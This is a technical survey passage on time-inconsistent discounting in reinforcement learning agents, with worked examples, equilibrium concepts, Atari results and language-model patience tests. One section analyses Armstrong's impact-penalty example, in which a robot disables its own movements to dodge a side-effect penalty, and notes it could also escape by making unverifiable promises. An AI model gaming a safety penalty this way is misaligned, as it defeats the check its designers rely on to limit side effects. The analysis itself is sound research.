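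Assigning a single value to each complete history cannot capture time-inconsistent preferences, even when every event in the history has a date. Lattimore and Hutter's two-step agent, which counts only the current reward and the next one, shows why. In their stopping problem, it can stop at step 2 for a reward of 2/3 or at step 3 for 3/4, and it receives no reward at step 1 in either case. At step 1 the agent prefers to stop at step 2, because it does not count the reward at step 3. At step 2 it counts both rewards and prefers to wait. A single value for each history would rank the two options the same way at both steps.

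| History | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total the agent counts at step 1 | Total the agent counts at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Stop at step 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Let *U* be any function that assigns a number to each complete history. *U* matches the agent's ranking at step 1 only if it gives the history that stops at step 2 the higher number, and it matches the ranking at step 2 only if it gives that history the lower number, so no function can match both rankings. Adding more detail to the histories does not help, because they already include every date and reward, and the agent compares the same two histories at both steps.

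The only way out is to let the value depend on when the agent does the judging as well as on the history. One can certainly write down a function *U*(history, *k*) that gives the right ranking for each step *k*. But this is just a list with a different objective for each step, like the columns of weights in the discount matrix. It accurately describes the disagreement between step 1 and step 2 without resolving it. (Whether one could instead find some objective that fits what the agent actually does, such as a taste for moving on, is a separate question about rationalising behaviour.)

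The Bellman equation fails because, at step 1, the two-step agent values the situation at step 2 as if one step remained, but when it reaches step 2, it values the same situation as if two steps remained. If a countdown of the remaining steps were added to the state, an agent that let it run from two to one to zero would be consistent. Shah originally had this agent in mind. The two-step agent instead resets its countdown to two at every step, so it remains inconsistent.

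Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, separates two conditions that the argument treats as one. The first is that the agent's preferences from a given state do not depend on the date or on how it reached that state. Pitis shows how to meet this condition by treating two histories as the same internal state if they end in the same situation and the agent would rank all remaining policies identically after either. The state then contains exactly the information that the ranking depends on. The second condition, dynamic consistency, is that the agent ranks two policies for the time after its next action the same way just before and just after taking that action. Pitis has to add this as a separate axiom. The two-step agent meets the first condition without a clock, because its ranking depends only on its place in the environment, but it still violates dynamic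 consistency.

The same distinction explains Krueger's example of AIXI, which can find the current step by counting the observations in its history. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* leaves open the choice of *m*ₖ, the last step whose reward AIXI counts when it plans at step *k*. AIXI's horizon at step *k* is *h*ₖ = *m*ₖ - *k* + 1 steps.

For a fixed lifetime, *m*ₖ, the last step whose reward AIXI counts at step *k*, is the same at every step. For a horizon of constant length *h*, *m*ₖ = *k* + *h* - 1, so each step adds a reward that AIXI previously left out. Remembering the whole observed history helps AIXI predict which rewards will follow each action, but it does not change which of those rewards AIXI adds up.

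Everitt and colleagues call time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", in which an agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. They fix the agent's lifetime and calculate each decision from the values of later decisions. The fixed lifetime is essential because, with a moving horizon, an agent that correctly predicted its later actions could still wish it were going to act differently. The drawback, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, is that the designer has to know in advance how long the agent will run.

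### Goals that need more than the date

In all these examples, the agent adds up its rewards, so past rewards cancel out of every comparison, but for other goals they do not. Suppose an agent only wants its total reward to reach 10, and on the last day it can choose between a certain 3 and an even chance of 6 or nothing. If it has collected 7 so far, it should take the 3. If it has collected 4, only the gamble can get it to 10. The date and the options are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot work out what to do from a state that contains nothing else.

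Goals of this kind are common in finance, where investors care about the risk of a bad total as well as the average. Moghimi and colleagues handle them by adding a running total called the stock to the state, a method that they trace to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). Under discounting, the agent has to express past rewards in today's units before it can add them to future ones. If the stock is *C*ₜ and the agent receives a reward *R*, the new stock is

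*C*ₜ₊₁ = (*C*ₜ + *R*) ÷ (*d*ₜ₊₁/*d*ₜ).

Under the hyperbolic weights used earlier, a reward of 4 on date 0 and 2 on date 1 are together worth 4 + 2/2 = 5, seen from date 0. The stock starts at 0, becomes 4 ÷ 1/2 = 8 on date 1, and becomes (8 + 2) ÷ 2/3 = 15 on date 2. A reward on date 2 has a weight of 1/3, so a stock of 15 on that date is worth the same 5 seen from date 0. In general, the agent's lifetime total, seen from date 0, equals *d*ₜ times the sum of its current stock and its future rewards in current units. The agent can therefore use the date and the stock to work out on any day how its remaining choices would affect the goal it had at the start.

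Moghimi and colleagues prove that an agent with a known end date can find an optimal plan by working backwards over states that include both quantities. The proof requires that if one plan is at least as good as another in every situation that might come next, it is also at least as good before the agent knows which situation will occur. Without the stock, an agent might apply its attitude to risk afresh to the remaining rewards, which would give it a new objective at every step, like an agent with a moving horizon.

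Moghimi and colleagues also use an investment problem to show how much the state can matter. An investor can pay for one goal halfway through a 30-period plan and another, worth twice as much, at the end. The state consists of the date and the investor's wealth. Agents that ignored risk reached the early goal in about 44 per cent of simulations with fixed-start hyperbolic weights, and in about 28 per cent with γ = 0.99. They describe this as capturing preference reversals, but the hyperbolic agent keeps to its plan, so any reversals are static. A geometric agent with a lower γ would also have favoured the early goal more, so the simulation illustrates impatience more directly than preference reversals.

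The past can also matter when an agent pursues several goals with different discount factors. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives the example of someone who can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, while work earns 0.3 with γ = 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives the following values.

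| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the person adds up the two sums in the same way tomorrow, it will look best to play that day too and work from the next. They end up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

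Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose each goal, and the combination of them, ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility and is dynamically consistent. Suppose also that the combination is indifferent whenever all the goals are, and that the method of combining works for any set of goals and gives each some influence. If the goals can have different discount factors, no combined preference that depends only on the current state and the remaining policy meets all these conditions.

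The proof starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights in every state. If two policies are equally good for play but not for work, the combined preference between them depends only on work, so postponing both by a step must shrink the difference in their combined value by work's discount factor. If they differ only for play, the same reasoning gives play's discount factor. But the combined preference can have only one discount factor for a given state and action, so the two factors must be equal.

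Letting the weights depend on history removes the inconsistency. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. In the example, the weights on the second day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, whereas working from that day on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned. The same adjustment kept Millner and Heal's partnership consistent.

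Pitis says that the agent has to remember having played, but in this example the date would be enough, because the weights after *t* days are always 0.5ᵗ and 0.9ᵗ. The agent needs more than the date if the discount factors depend on what it does, which Pitis's theorem allows. Suppose play's factor were 0.5 after a day of play but 0.9 after a day of work. After two days, play's weight would be 0.25 if the agent had played on both and 0.81 if it had worked on both. Even then, the agent would only need to store one running number per goal, not its whole history.

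Pitis also doubts that consistency is always worth having, since it means following the first day's preferences forever. That may suit a person with a deadline, but a system that serves several generations of people would be carrying out the wishes of the earliest one. As a compromise, Pitis suggests letting the influence of earlier preferences fade gradually. In a version of the example where the person comes to prefer playing once every ten days, under one setting the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.2. An agent that followed only its current preferences each day would play for the first five days, which would be worth 2.635. Allowing a small amount of inconsistency can thus let the agent adapt later while losing little value by the first day's preferences.

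### Hyperbolic agents on Atari games

Experiments with hyperbolic discounting also show the difference between having a clock and having a consistent objective. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) adapted standard learning methods, which are designed for geometric weights, to hyperbolic ones. The average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is exactly the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + *t*), so an agent can learn the value of each action under several γs and approximate its hyperbolic value with a weighted average.

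Fedus and colleagues first tested this in a simple environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Longer paths lead to larger rewards but expose the agent to an unknown danger for longer. The hyperbolic agent estimated path values much more accurately than agents with a single γ. But the agent made only one decision, at the start, so the test could not distinguish sliding weights from fixed-start ones.

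Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a game-playing agent, and it improved the results in 14 of 19 Atari games. The improvement did not seem to come from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting, because a version that learned values for several γs but used only one to choose actions did about as well. They concluded that predicting rewards over several horizons helps the network learn, whichever discount function the agent acts on.

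Their agent also averages its values for the different γ with the same weights at every step. In an online summary of their later work, Moghimi and colleagues explain that this resets the agent's "time zero" at every step, so the agent has sliding weights and may abandon its own plans. Schultheis and colleagues had already noted that a policy that never changes cannot reproduce the reversals that hyperbolic discounting is meant to capture. The correction is the same as for the goals of work and play. After *t* steps, the agent multiplies the weight on each γ by γᵗ, which gradually shifts its decisions towards the values computed with larger γ.

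Moghimi and colleagues tested this correction on 50 Atari games, leaving out a few that are especially hard. They trained each agent on each game with three random seeds, for 10 million steps (40 million frames), a fifth of the usual length. The consistent agent received the time step as an input and adjusted its weights as the game went on. They compared it with an agent like that of Fedus and colleagues, which had fixed weights and did not receive the time step, and with a version of that agent that did. Two other agents chose actions using geometric discounting.

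| Agent compared with the consistent one | Given the time? | Games in which the consistent agent scored higher | Consistent agent's median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights | no | 39 of 50 | 18.14% |
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights | yes | 33 of 50 | 8.02% |
| Learns ten γs, acts on the largest | no | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Learns and acts on γ = 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The comparison with the fixed-weight agent that knew the time is the most direct test of the reply to Krueger. Both agents had the same information and differed only in how they weighed future rewards. The consistent agent still did better, but its lead was smaller than against the agent without a clock, which suggests that some of the original gap came from having a clock. If each game were a coin toss between the two agents, the chance of either one winning at least 33 of the 50 would be about 3 per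 cent. With three training runs per game, the results for individual games are much less certain.

A more basic difficulty in interpreting these results is that the scores do not apply the hyperbolic weights. They are average total rewards per game, after clipping, which limits the size of each reward and is commonly used to keep training stable. The consistent agent aims to maximise a sum in which early rewards count more, but the score counts a clipped reward equally whenever it arrives. This may favour a more patient agent, and the consistent agent becomes more patient as the game goes on. With exact hyperbolic weights at the setting Moghimi and colleagues used, it would start by giving a reward 20 steps away half the weight of an immediate one. After 500 steps, it would give a reward 20 steps away 96 per cent of the weight, while the fixed-weight agent would still give it half. Some of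 the consistent agent's lead may therefore be due to its patience rather than its consistency.

Patience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in 36 games the consistent agent also beat the agent that always acted on its largest γ. But the largest-γ agent had no clock, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of consistency either. A clearer test would give every agent a clock and score them all on the hyperbolic sum from the first step, which the consistent agent tries to maximise.

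## What agents do when their present and future preferences conflict

An agent that weights rewards by their delay from the present can reject the plan it made a step ago, even if it tracks time perfectly. It can respond to this conflict in three ways. A naive agent makes the plan that looks best now, takes the first action, and plans again at the next step. A resolute agent makes one plan at the start and follows it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later actions and chooses the best current action given them.

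In *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021), Lesmana and Pun credit Strotz with describing two responses for people who know they are inconsistent. The resolute response is to commit to the first plan, and the sophisticated response, for someone who can't or won't commit, is to look for a plan they will still be willing to follow later. A naive agent is unaware of the problem. Lesmana and Pun count Robert Pollak's *Consistent Planning* (1968) among the early works that treated the sophisticated agent's search as a game, though less formally than later ones.

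### Three definitions

Skalse and Abate turn these descriptions into definitions for reinforcement learning. Let *h* be the history so far, and let *V*ⁿ(*h*, π) be the expected value of following policy π from then on, where the next reward has weight *d*(*n*), the one after it *d*(*n* + 1), and so on. Discounting starts at the beginning of the history if *n* is the number of steps already taken, and at the present if *n* is 0.

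- A policy is resolute if, after every history *h* of any length *n*, no other policy has a higher *V*ⁿ.
- It is naive if, after every history, each action it might take is the first action of some policy that maximises *V*⁰.
- It is sophisticated if, after every history, each action it might take maximises *V*⁰ on the assumption that the policy itself will choose all the later actions.

With geometric weights, a later starting point multiplies every value by the same constant, so all three definitions give the ordinary optimal policies. With other weights, the definitions can give different policies. In the gym example, the resolute agent joins and exercises, the naive agent joins and goes home, and the sophisticated agent never joins.

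The three agents also differ in whether they need to know how much time has passed. Skalse and Abate prove that in any task certain to end within a fixed number of steps, there is at least one naive policy and one sophisticated policy that depend only on the current state. A resolute agent may need to know the time as well as the state, as may any agent that discounts rewards from a fixed starting point.

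### Taking 8 because 9 is out of reach

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the three agents each end up with different rewards. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, at step 2 it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and then receive 3 at step 3. When the agent decides at step 1, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. When it decides at step 2, it weights rewards at the two remaining steps by 3 and 1.

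| Plan | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | no longer available |
| Go on, then finish | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on twice | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

At step 1, going on twice looks best. At step 2, the agent prefers to finish, because 9 is more than 6. (The paper's inequality mistakenly uses the step-1 weights for one of these plans, which would make them equal at 9.) The resolute agent goes on twice and gets 9 by its original weights. The naive agent sets out to do the same, changes its mind and gets 5. The sophisticated agent foresees the change of mind and takes the 8.

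Suppose the reward for finishing at step 2 falls from 3 to 1. Finishing is then worth only 3 at step 2, so the agent will go on, and at step 1 it can count on getting 9. The agent has gained from a cut in one of its rewards. An agent that maximised a single weighted sum could not respond this way. If it strictly preferred finishing at once to going on twice, the cut would not change that preference, because it affects neither plan. Lattimore and Hutter use a random mixture of two such environments to prove that sophisticated behaviour is not always ordinary maximisation with a different set of weights.

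### Equilibrium among selves

To analyse sophisticated agents, game theorists treat the agent at each step as a separate player, or "self", who controls only that step's action. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no self could do better, judged by its own weights, by changing its action while all the others keep to the policy. This must hold after every possible history, including those the policy never leads to. In the example, finishing at once is part of an equilibrium only because the second self would finish at step 2 if the first self had waited.

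If the task has a last step, one can find an equilibrium by working backwards from it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that endless tasks also have one, provided that the agent has finitely many actions and observations and that rewards far in the future contribute almost nothing. They cut the task off after *N* steps and find an equilibrium of the shortened task. These equilibria may keep changing as *N* grows, but some sequence of them agrees on longer and longer stretches of behaviour, and the policy that this sequence approaches is an equilibrium of the full task. If some self could gain by departing from that policy, it could also gain by departing from the equilibrium of one of the shortened tasks, because the omitted rewards are too small to matter.

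An equilibrium prevents endless postponement, but there may be more than one. In the stopping problem, the reward for stopping rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. A two-step agent's current self should wait for the larger reward if the next self will stop. Otherwise it should stop now, because it cares about nothing after the next step. The selves must therefore alternate, which gives exactly two equilibria, one in which they stop at odd steps and one in which they stop at even steps.

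Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose between the two equilibria, since it moves first, and would choose the even one to get 2/3 instead of 1/2. But the second self could reason the same way. It would prefer the odd equilibrium, in which the agent stops at step 3 for 3/4, and the third self would switch back again. If every self may choose the equilibrium, the agent never stops. The selves need a way to settle permanently on one equilibrium, and Lattimore and Hutter regard the lack of such a way as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

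Ties can also produce several equilibria, even in short tasks. In the example with the 8 and the 9, if the reward at step 3 rises from 3 to 6, the second self is indifferent, with 9 either way. The first self, however, values going on at 15 if the second self also goes on and at 5 if the second self finishes. Both "finish at once, and finish at step 2 if you get there" and "go on twice" are equilibria. Tossing a fair coin at each step is not an equilibrium, because the second self's coin toss makes going on worth 10 to the first self, who should then always go on. Skalse and Abate show that hyperbolic weights can cause the same problem. To study a single sophisticated policy, they choose the one that splits its probability evenly between tied actions, and they prove that every task certain to end within a fixed number of steps has exactly one such policy.

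### Paying for a lock

If the agent in the original example could lock in its step-2 choice, it could get a weighted total of 9 instead of 8. Its first reward has a weight of 2, so the sophisticated agent would give up almost half a unit of that reward to lock in that choice.

Stuart Armstrong's July 2020 post, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, proposed this willingness to pay as a test. An agent is time-inconsistent between two times if it would pay at the earlier time to restrict what it can do at the later one. Armstrong excludes game theory, where a perfectly consistent agent may want to limit its own options to influence someone else. The test also misses naive agents, which need a lock most but won't pay for one because they expect to go on at step 2 anyway.

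Armstrong applied the test to impact penalties, which are meant to stop an AI system from causing side effects while it pursues its goal. One version, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue some other goal. In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid gets a reward for reaching a blue button, and the other goal is to reach a red one. From *n* steps away, the red button's reward has a discounted value of γⁿ, so the penalty for moving one step closer is γⁿ⁻¹ - γⁿ. The middle terms cancel when these penalties are added, so the total penalty for walking from seven squares away to three is γ³ - γ⁷, or about 0.25 if γ = 0.9.

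The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps but passes within three squares of the red one. A 46-step detour stays at least seven squares away. Armstrong then lets the robot disable its own ability to move south, towards the red button, for a number of turns. The robot incurs one penalty for making the red button harder to reach. It can then take the direct route without further penalty, because passing near the red button no longer lets it reach the button quickly. This plan is better for the robot than either original route, so it restricts its own later choices and fails the test.

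However, the robot never planned to go south. Armstrong points out that it gives up only actions it would not have taken, so it has no later change of mind to prevent. The robot need not be inconsistent under the definition used so far, which is based on whether the best plan stays best. It prefers the lock because its penalty depends on what it *could* do.

Armstrong reached much the same diagnosis two days later in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* A penalty that depends only on states, even if it includes the previous state, is an ordinary reward function and gives the agent no reason to restrict itself. The inconsistency arises when the penalty depends on the best the agent could achieve with the actions available to it. Adding the lock to the state removes the inconsistency formally, because "unable to go south" becomes a state in which the command to go south does nothing.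 The robot then maximises an ordinary reward, but it still disables its own movements. Armstrong concluded that maximising a reward is not enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

A designer who wants the penalty to work has to prevent this behaviour, whatever it is called. A commenter, sudhanshu_kasewa, observed that the trick depends on how the penalty is calculated. If a separate system calculates it as though the robot could still move freely, the lock doesn't reduce the penalty. If that system accepts the robot's claims about what it can no longer do, the robot could escape the penalty without a lock by promising never to take a heavily penalised action.

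### Computing an equilibrium

A sophisticated agent has to find its equilibrium. This is harder than finding an ordinary optimal policy because the agent's selves value the same situation differently. For tasks with a fixed last step, Lesmana and Pun's method keeps separate estimates of how much each earlier self values each later reward. It works backwards from the last step, using the differences between these estimates to correct the values.

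Policy iteration also needs a different definition of improvement when preferences are time-inconsistent. Standard policy iteration alternates between calculating the value of a policy and switching to actions that look better, and each new policy is at least as good as the last one in every state. With inconsistent preferences, a switch that helps the agent's self at one time can harm its self at another. Lesmana and Pun count a change as an improvement if it helps the self who makes it, given what later selves will now do. Their procedure settles changes from the last step backwards and ends at an equilibrium.

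*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies endless tasks in which each self discounts geometrically, but the discount factor γ changes as the agent ages. In the paper's example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 4 per step. It can also move to a second place for a reward of 0 and return for a reward of 10, or move permanently to a third place for a reward of 4 and then receive 3 per step. The first self has γ = 0.1, and all later selves have γ = 0.8.

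The first self would prefer to stay put forever, which it values at 4.44. But later selves would start going back and forth to collect the rewards of 10, which lowers the value of staying to 4.10. The first self therefore moves to the third place, which it values at 4.33. This equilibrium is worse for the first self than the plan it wanted, and it leaves the next self with a total of 15 when it could have had 22.2 at the starting place.

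Gan and colleagues prove that if γ settles towards a value with essentially only one optimal policy, all selves after some step can share that policy, and one can work out the earlier selves' choices backwards from there. Deciding whether any equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding an optimal policy with a constant γ does take only polynomial time. Gan and colleagues also give an algorithm for approximate equilibria, in which no self can gain more than a small amount by deviating. This algorithm needs weaker assumptions, and its running time depends on how quickly γ settles.

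Work published in 2026 often smooths the problem with entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a bonus, scaled by a number λ, for choosing its actions at random. The best response is then to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(value/λ), so a small change in the values can no longer make the agent switch completely from one action to another.

Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, prove that policy iteration converges to a regularized equilibrium in continuous time, with an error that shrinks exponentially. They show that successive estimates get closer and closer to each other, which proves both that the process converges and that an equilibrium exists. They used this approach because they could not show that each policy improves on the last and did not know in advance that an equilibrium existed.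 The proof requires smooth, bounded rewards and dynamics, and an agent that can influence the average direction in which the system moves but not the size of its random fluctuations. For tasks without an end, it also requires strong enough discounting.

In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) study discrete-time problems that can have infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, as long as the agent does not tend to drift towards ever more extreme states. They prove that equilibria exist with the entropy bonus, and that some sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original problem as λ shrinks to zero. Policy iteration finds the regularised equilibrium if discounting is strong enough, but they construct a simple case in which it fails.

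An agent in a bad situation might face a cost of 2 for each step it stays and a one-time cost of 6 to leave. It weights a cost at the next step half as much as the same cost now, but after that the weights fall by only about 1 per cent per step. If the agent is sure to leave at the next step, it should stay for now, because 2 + 6/2 = 5 is less than 6. If it would otherwise stay forever, the total cost of staying is about 101, so it should leave immediately. Policy iteration therefore switches between staying and leaving forever.

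The agent's present and future selves have an equilibrium in which, if we ignore the small bonus, the agent leaves with a probability of about 0.48 at each step, which makes it indifferent between staying and leaving. An agent that can count its steps can instead leave at the first step whose number is divisible by three. The penalty for waiting is 5 one step before that and about 5.9 two steps before, so in both cases the agent should wait. Once it reaches that step, waiting for the next multiple of three would carry a penalty of about 6.9, so it should leave. A clock therefore lets the agent's selves coordinate without randomising, although it cannot make their preferences consistent.

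Making λ very small does not solve the problem either. Cao and Wang's error bound has two parts. One shrinks as λ does, because the bonus distorts the problem less. The other shrinks with each round of policy iteration, but more slowly for smaller λ, and if λ is too small, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

All these methods except Lesmana and Pun's learning algorithms assume that the agent knows how its environment works. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) present an algorithm that learns an equilibrium from experience without an entropy bonus. They point out that the conditions in Huang and colleagues' proof exclude some classic problems in finance. Their algorithm holds its estimates of the later selves' preferences fixed, improves the policy as in an ordinary time-consistent problem, updates the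 estimates and repeats. They prove convergence only for the estimate updates. In two investment problems with known solutions, the learned policies came close to the equilibrium, but the results varied more from run to run with non-exponential discounting than with exponential discounting.

### The planner in AIXIjs

Many planning programs are naive because they replan at every step instead of looking for an equilibrium. One example is the simulated agent of Lamont and colleagues that kept postponing a large reward. It ran in AIXIjs, a web-based simulator for general reinforcement learning agents, and planned up to ten steps ahead by sampling possible futures instead of comparing them all. The researchers counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan made one step earlier. At the hyperbolic setting κ = 1.8, all 200 actions were inconsistent.

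The result is unclear because the weights given in the paper should not have produced it. The paper weights a reward *t* steps away by 1/(1 + κ*t*). With κ = 1.8, immediately starting the six-step route to the reward of 1,000 is worth 100, while taking the small reward of 4 first and then starting is worth about 89. Postponing would look better only if κ were about 8 or more, but the highest value tested was 3. The paper also reports that the agent became far-sighted when κ rose above 1.8, although a larger κ makes these weights fall faster.

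Some of the discrepancy may come from the sampling. With geometric weights at γ = 0.4, the long route is worth at least 10.2 and the small rewards at most 6.7. The agent still took the small rewards, so the search seems to have undervalued distant rewards. The simulation therefore does not show that these hyperbolic weights caused the postponement.

### What an observer can learn about the rewards

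Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. It usually assumes geometric discounting, which fits poorly when the agent is a person who discounts hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate asked how much an observer could learn about such an agent with unlimited data. They assumed the agent is slightly noisy and chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that depend on the differences between the actions' values.

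The behaviour of a naive or sophisticated agent reveals only the differences in value between the actions available in each state, and many different rewards can produce the same differences. Suppose an agent gives the current reward a weight of 1 and the next reward a weight of 1/2. It can refuse an offer and receive 0, or accept it and receive one reward now and another at the next step. Accepting is worth 0.5 if the rewards are -2 and then 5, and also if they are 2 and then -3, so the agent behaves identically in both cases. But an assistant that used γ = 0.9 on the agent's behalf should accept the first offer, which it would value at 2.5, and refuse the second, which it would value at -0.7.

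Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises, for any rewards, in every task that is certain to end and lets the agent influence which states it reaches, unless the observed agent and the new one give the same relative weight to the next step. This also holds for resolute agents, although no one has yet described exactly what can be inferred from their behaviour. So watching someone with hyperbolic preferences is not enough to work out what a consistent version of that person would do.

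The theorem concerns behaviour in one fixed environment. In the example, offering the first reward on its own would resolve the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that reduces the ambiguity for exponential agents by combining several environments. The observer also has to know which kind of agent it is watching, because someone who never joins a gym may be sophisticated or may just see no benefit in exercise.

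### Language models choosing between sooner and later rewards

Researchers have begun to give language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure human impatience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) uses a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller amount soon and a larger one later to estimate *k* in the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + *kt*), where *t* is the delay in days. The models had values below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models.

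This patience changed when the models reasoned step by step, which made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also shifted the smaller model's preference directly by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which multiplied its odds of choosing a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4.

A further experiment tested whether models take a deadline into account. In 960 prompts, a model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could meet it, but the 4-billion-parameter model still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the larger sum. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones,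 including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that met the deadline at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

Neither test can show that a model's preferences are time-inconsistent, because the models made all their choices from a single point in time. Halevy's students showed that such choices can suggest inconsistency where there is none or miss it where it exists. A proper test would repeat the question shortly before the first payment date, keeping the payment dates the same. An experimenter could do this with a language model without waiting, by stating a later date in the prompt, but the answers would be informative only if the model accepted that date as the present.

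## How an agent can work out what time it is

An experimenter can tell a language model the date by writing it into the prompt. Many of the agents described so far were given the time in a similar way. Pardo and colleagues told their robots how much of the episode remained, and Moghimi and colleagues told their Atari agent how many steps it had taken. If the length of the episode is known, either number can be calculated from the other. Otherwise the two can vary independently, as can two other quantities that people call "the time".

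| Quantity | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Calendar date, including the hour | whether to set out for an office that closes at five |
| The agent's age | how to weight a reward, if the weights count from the agent's first day |
| Time since an event | when to take a loaf out of the oven |
| Time remaining | whether a robot with a low battery should recharge or wait |

An agent can know how long it has been running without knowing the date. It can work out the date if it also knows when it started, and it can work out how much time remains from the date if it knows when the task ends.

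An agent cannot infer how much time remains from its age if it knows that it has a fixed probability γ of surviving each step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that such an agent always has the same expected time ahead of it, so it has no reason to change its strategy as it ages. With γ = 0.9, it can expect ten more steps at the start and ten more after a thousand. But if the agent does not know the chance of the run ending, having lasted a thousand steps is good evidence that the chance is small, so its age helps it estimate the time remaining.

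### Counting steps

An agent with perfect recall never forgets an action or an observation. It can find its step count by counting the entries in its record, but only if it stores one for each decision, even when nothing happens. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) defines remembering the past and knowing the time separately. A system is synchronous for an agent if any two situations that the agent can't tell apart occur at the same time. The agent has perfect recall if any two situations that it can't tell apart follow the same sequence of internal states, counting consecutive repeats of a state once.

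In Halpern's example, Alice tosses two coins, and Bob learns how the first one landed only after the second toss. If Bob's internal state is blank both before and after the first toss, he can't tell whether it has happened, even though he has forgotten nothing. Halpern makes the system synchronous by adding a "tick" entry to Bob's state. An agent that stores every observation separately, including repeated ones, doesn't need added ticks because its record already grows with each observation.

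A count of ticks still does not give the elapsed hours, because steps can differ in length. If the can-collecting robot's searches take 20 minutes and its recharges take two hours, ten steps take 3 hours 20 minutes if they are all searches and 11 hours 40 minutes if half are recharges. A robot that remembers its actions and knows how long each one takes can add up the durations. If each search instead takes either 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability, independently of the others, the robot's likely error grows with the number of searches. After 100 searches, it should estimate that 33 hours 20 minutes have passed, with a standard deviation of 1 hour 40 minutes. If someone switches the robot off overnight, its record has no entries for that time.

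### The clock as a hidden part of the state

The robot can treat the clock as it treated its battery when it had no gauge, as a part of the world that it has to infer. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has six components:

- a set of world states *s*;
- a set of actions *a*;
- the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
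- the expected reward *R*(*s*, *a*);
- a set of observations *o*;
- the probability *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) that the agent observes *o* when action *a* has led to *s*′.

A modeller includes the time by adding a clock reading to the state *s* and advancing it after each action by however long the action took. The agent doesn't see the reading, but it may see things that depend on the time, such as daylight.

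The agent's belief state *b* gives a probability *b*(*s*) to each world state. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*).

The sum computes the probability of each new state from the old belief and the action, the factor *O* puts more weight on states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

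Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is a goal. The other three look identical. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west, but it stays put if a wall is in the way. At first it considers squares 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. It moves east and does not see the goal. From square 2 it would probably have reached the goal, so it probably started elsewhere. It now assigns a probability of 0.10 to square 1 and 0.45 each to squares 2 and 4. After a second move east without seeing the goal, it assigns 0.74 to square 4. The agent has worked out roughly where it is from the absence of an event, and elapsed time often provides the same kind of evidence.

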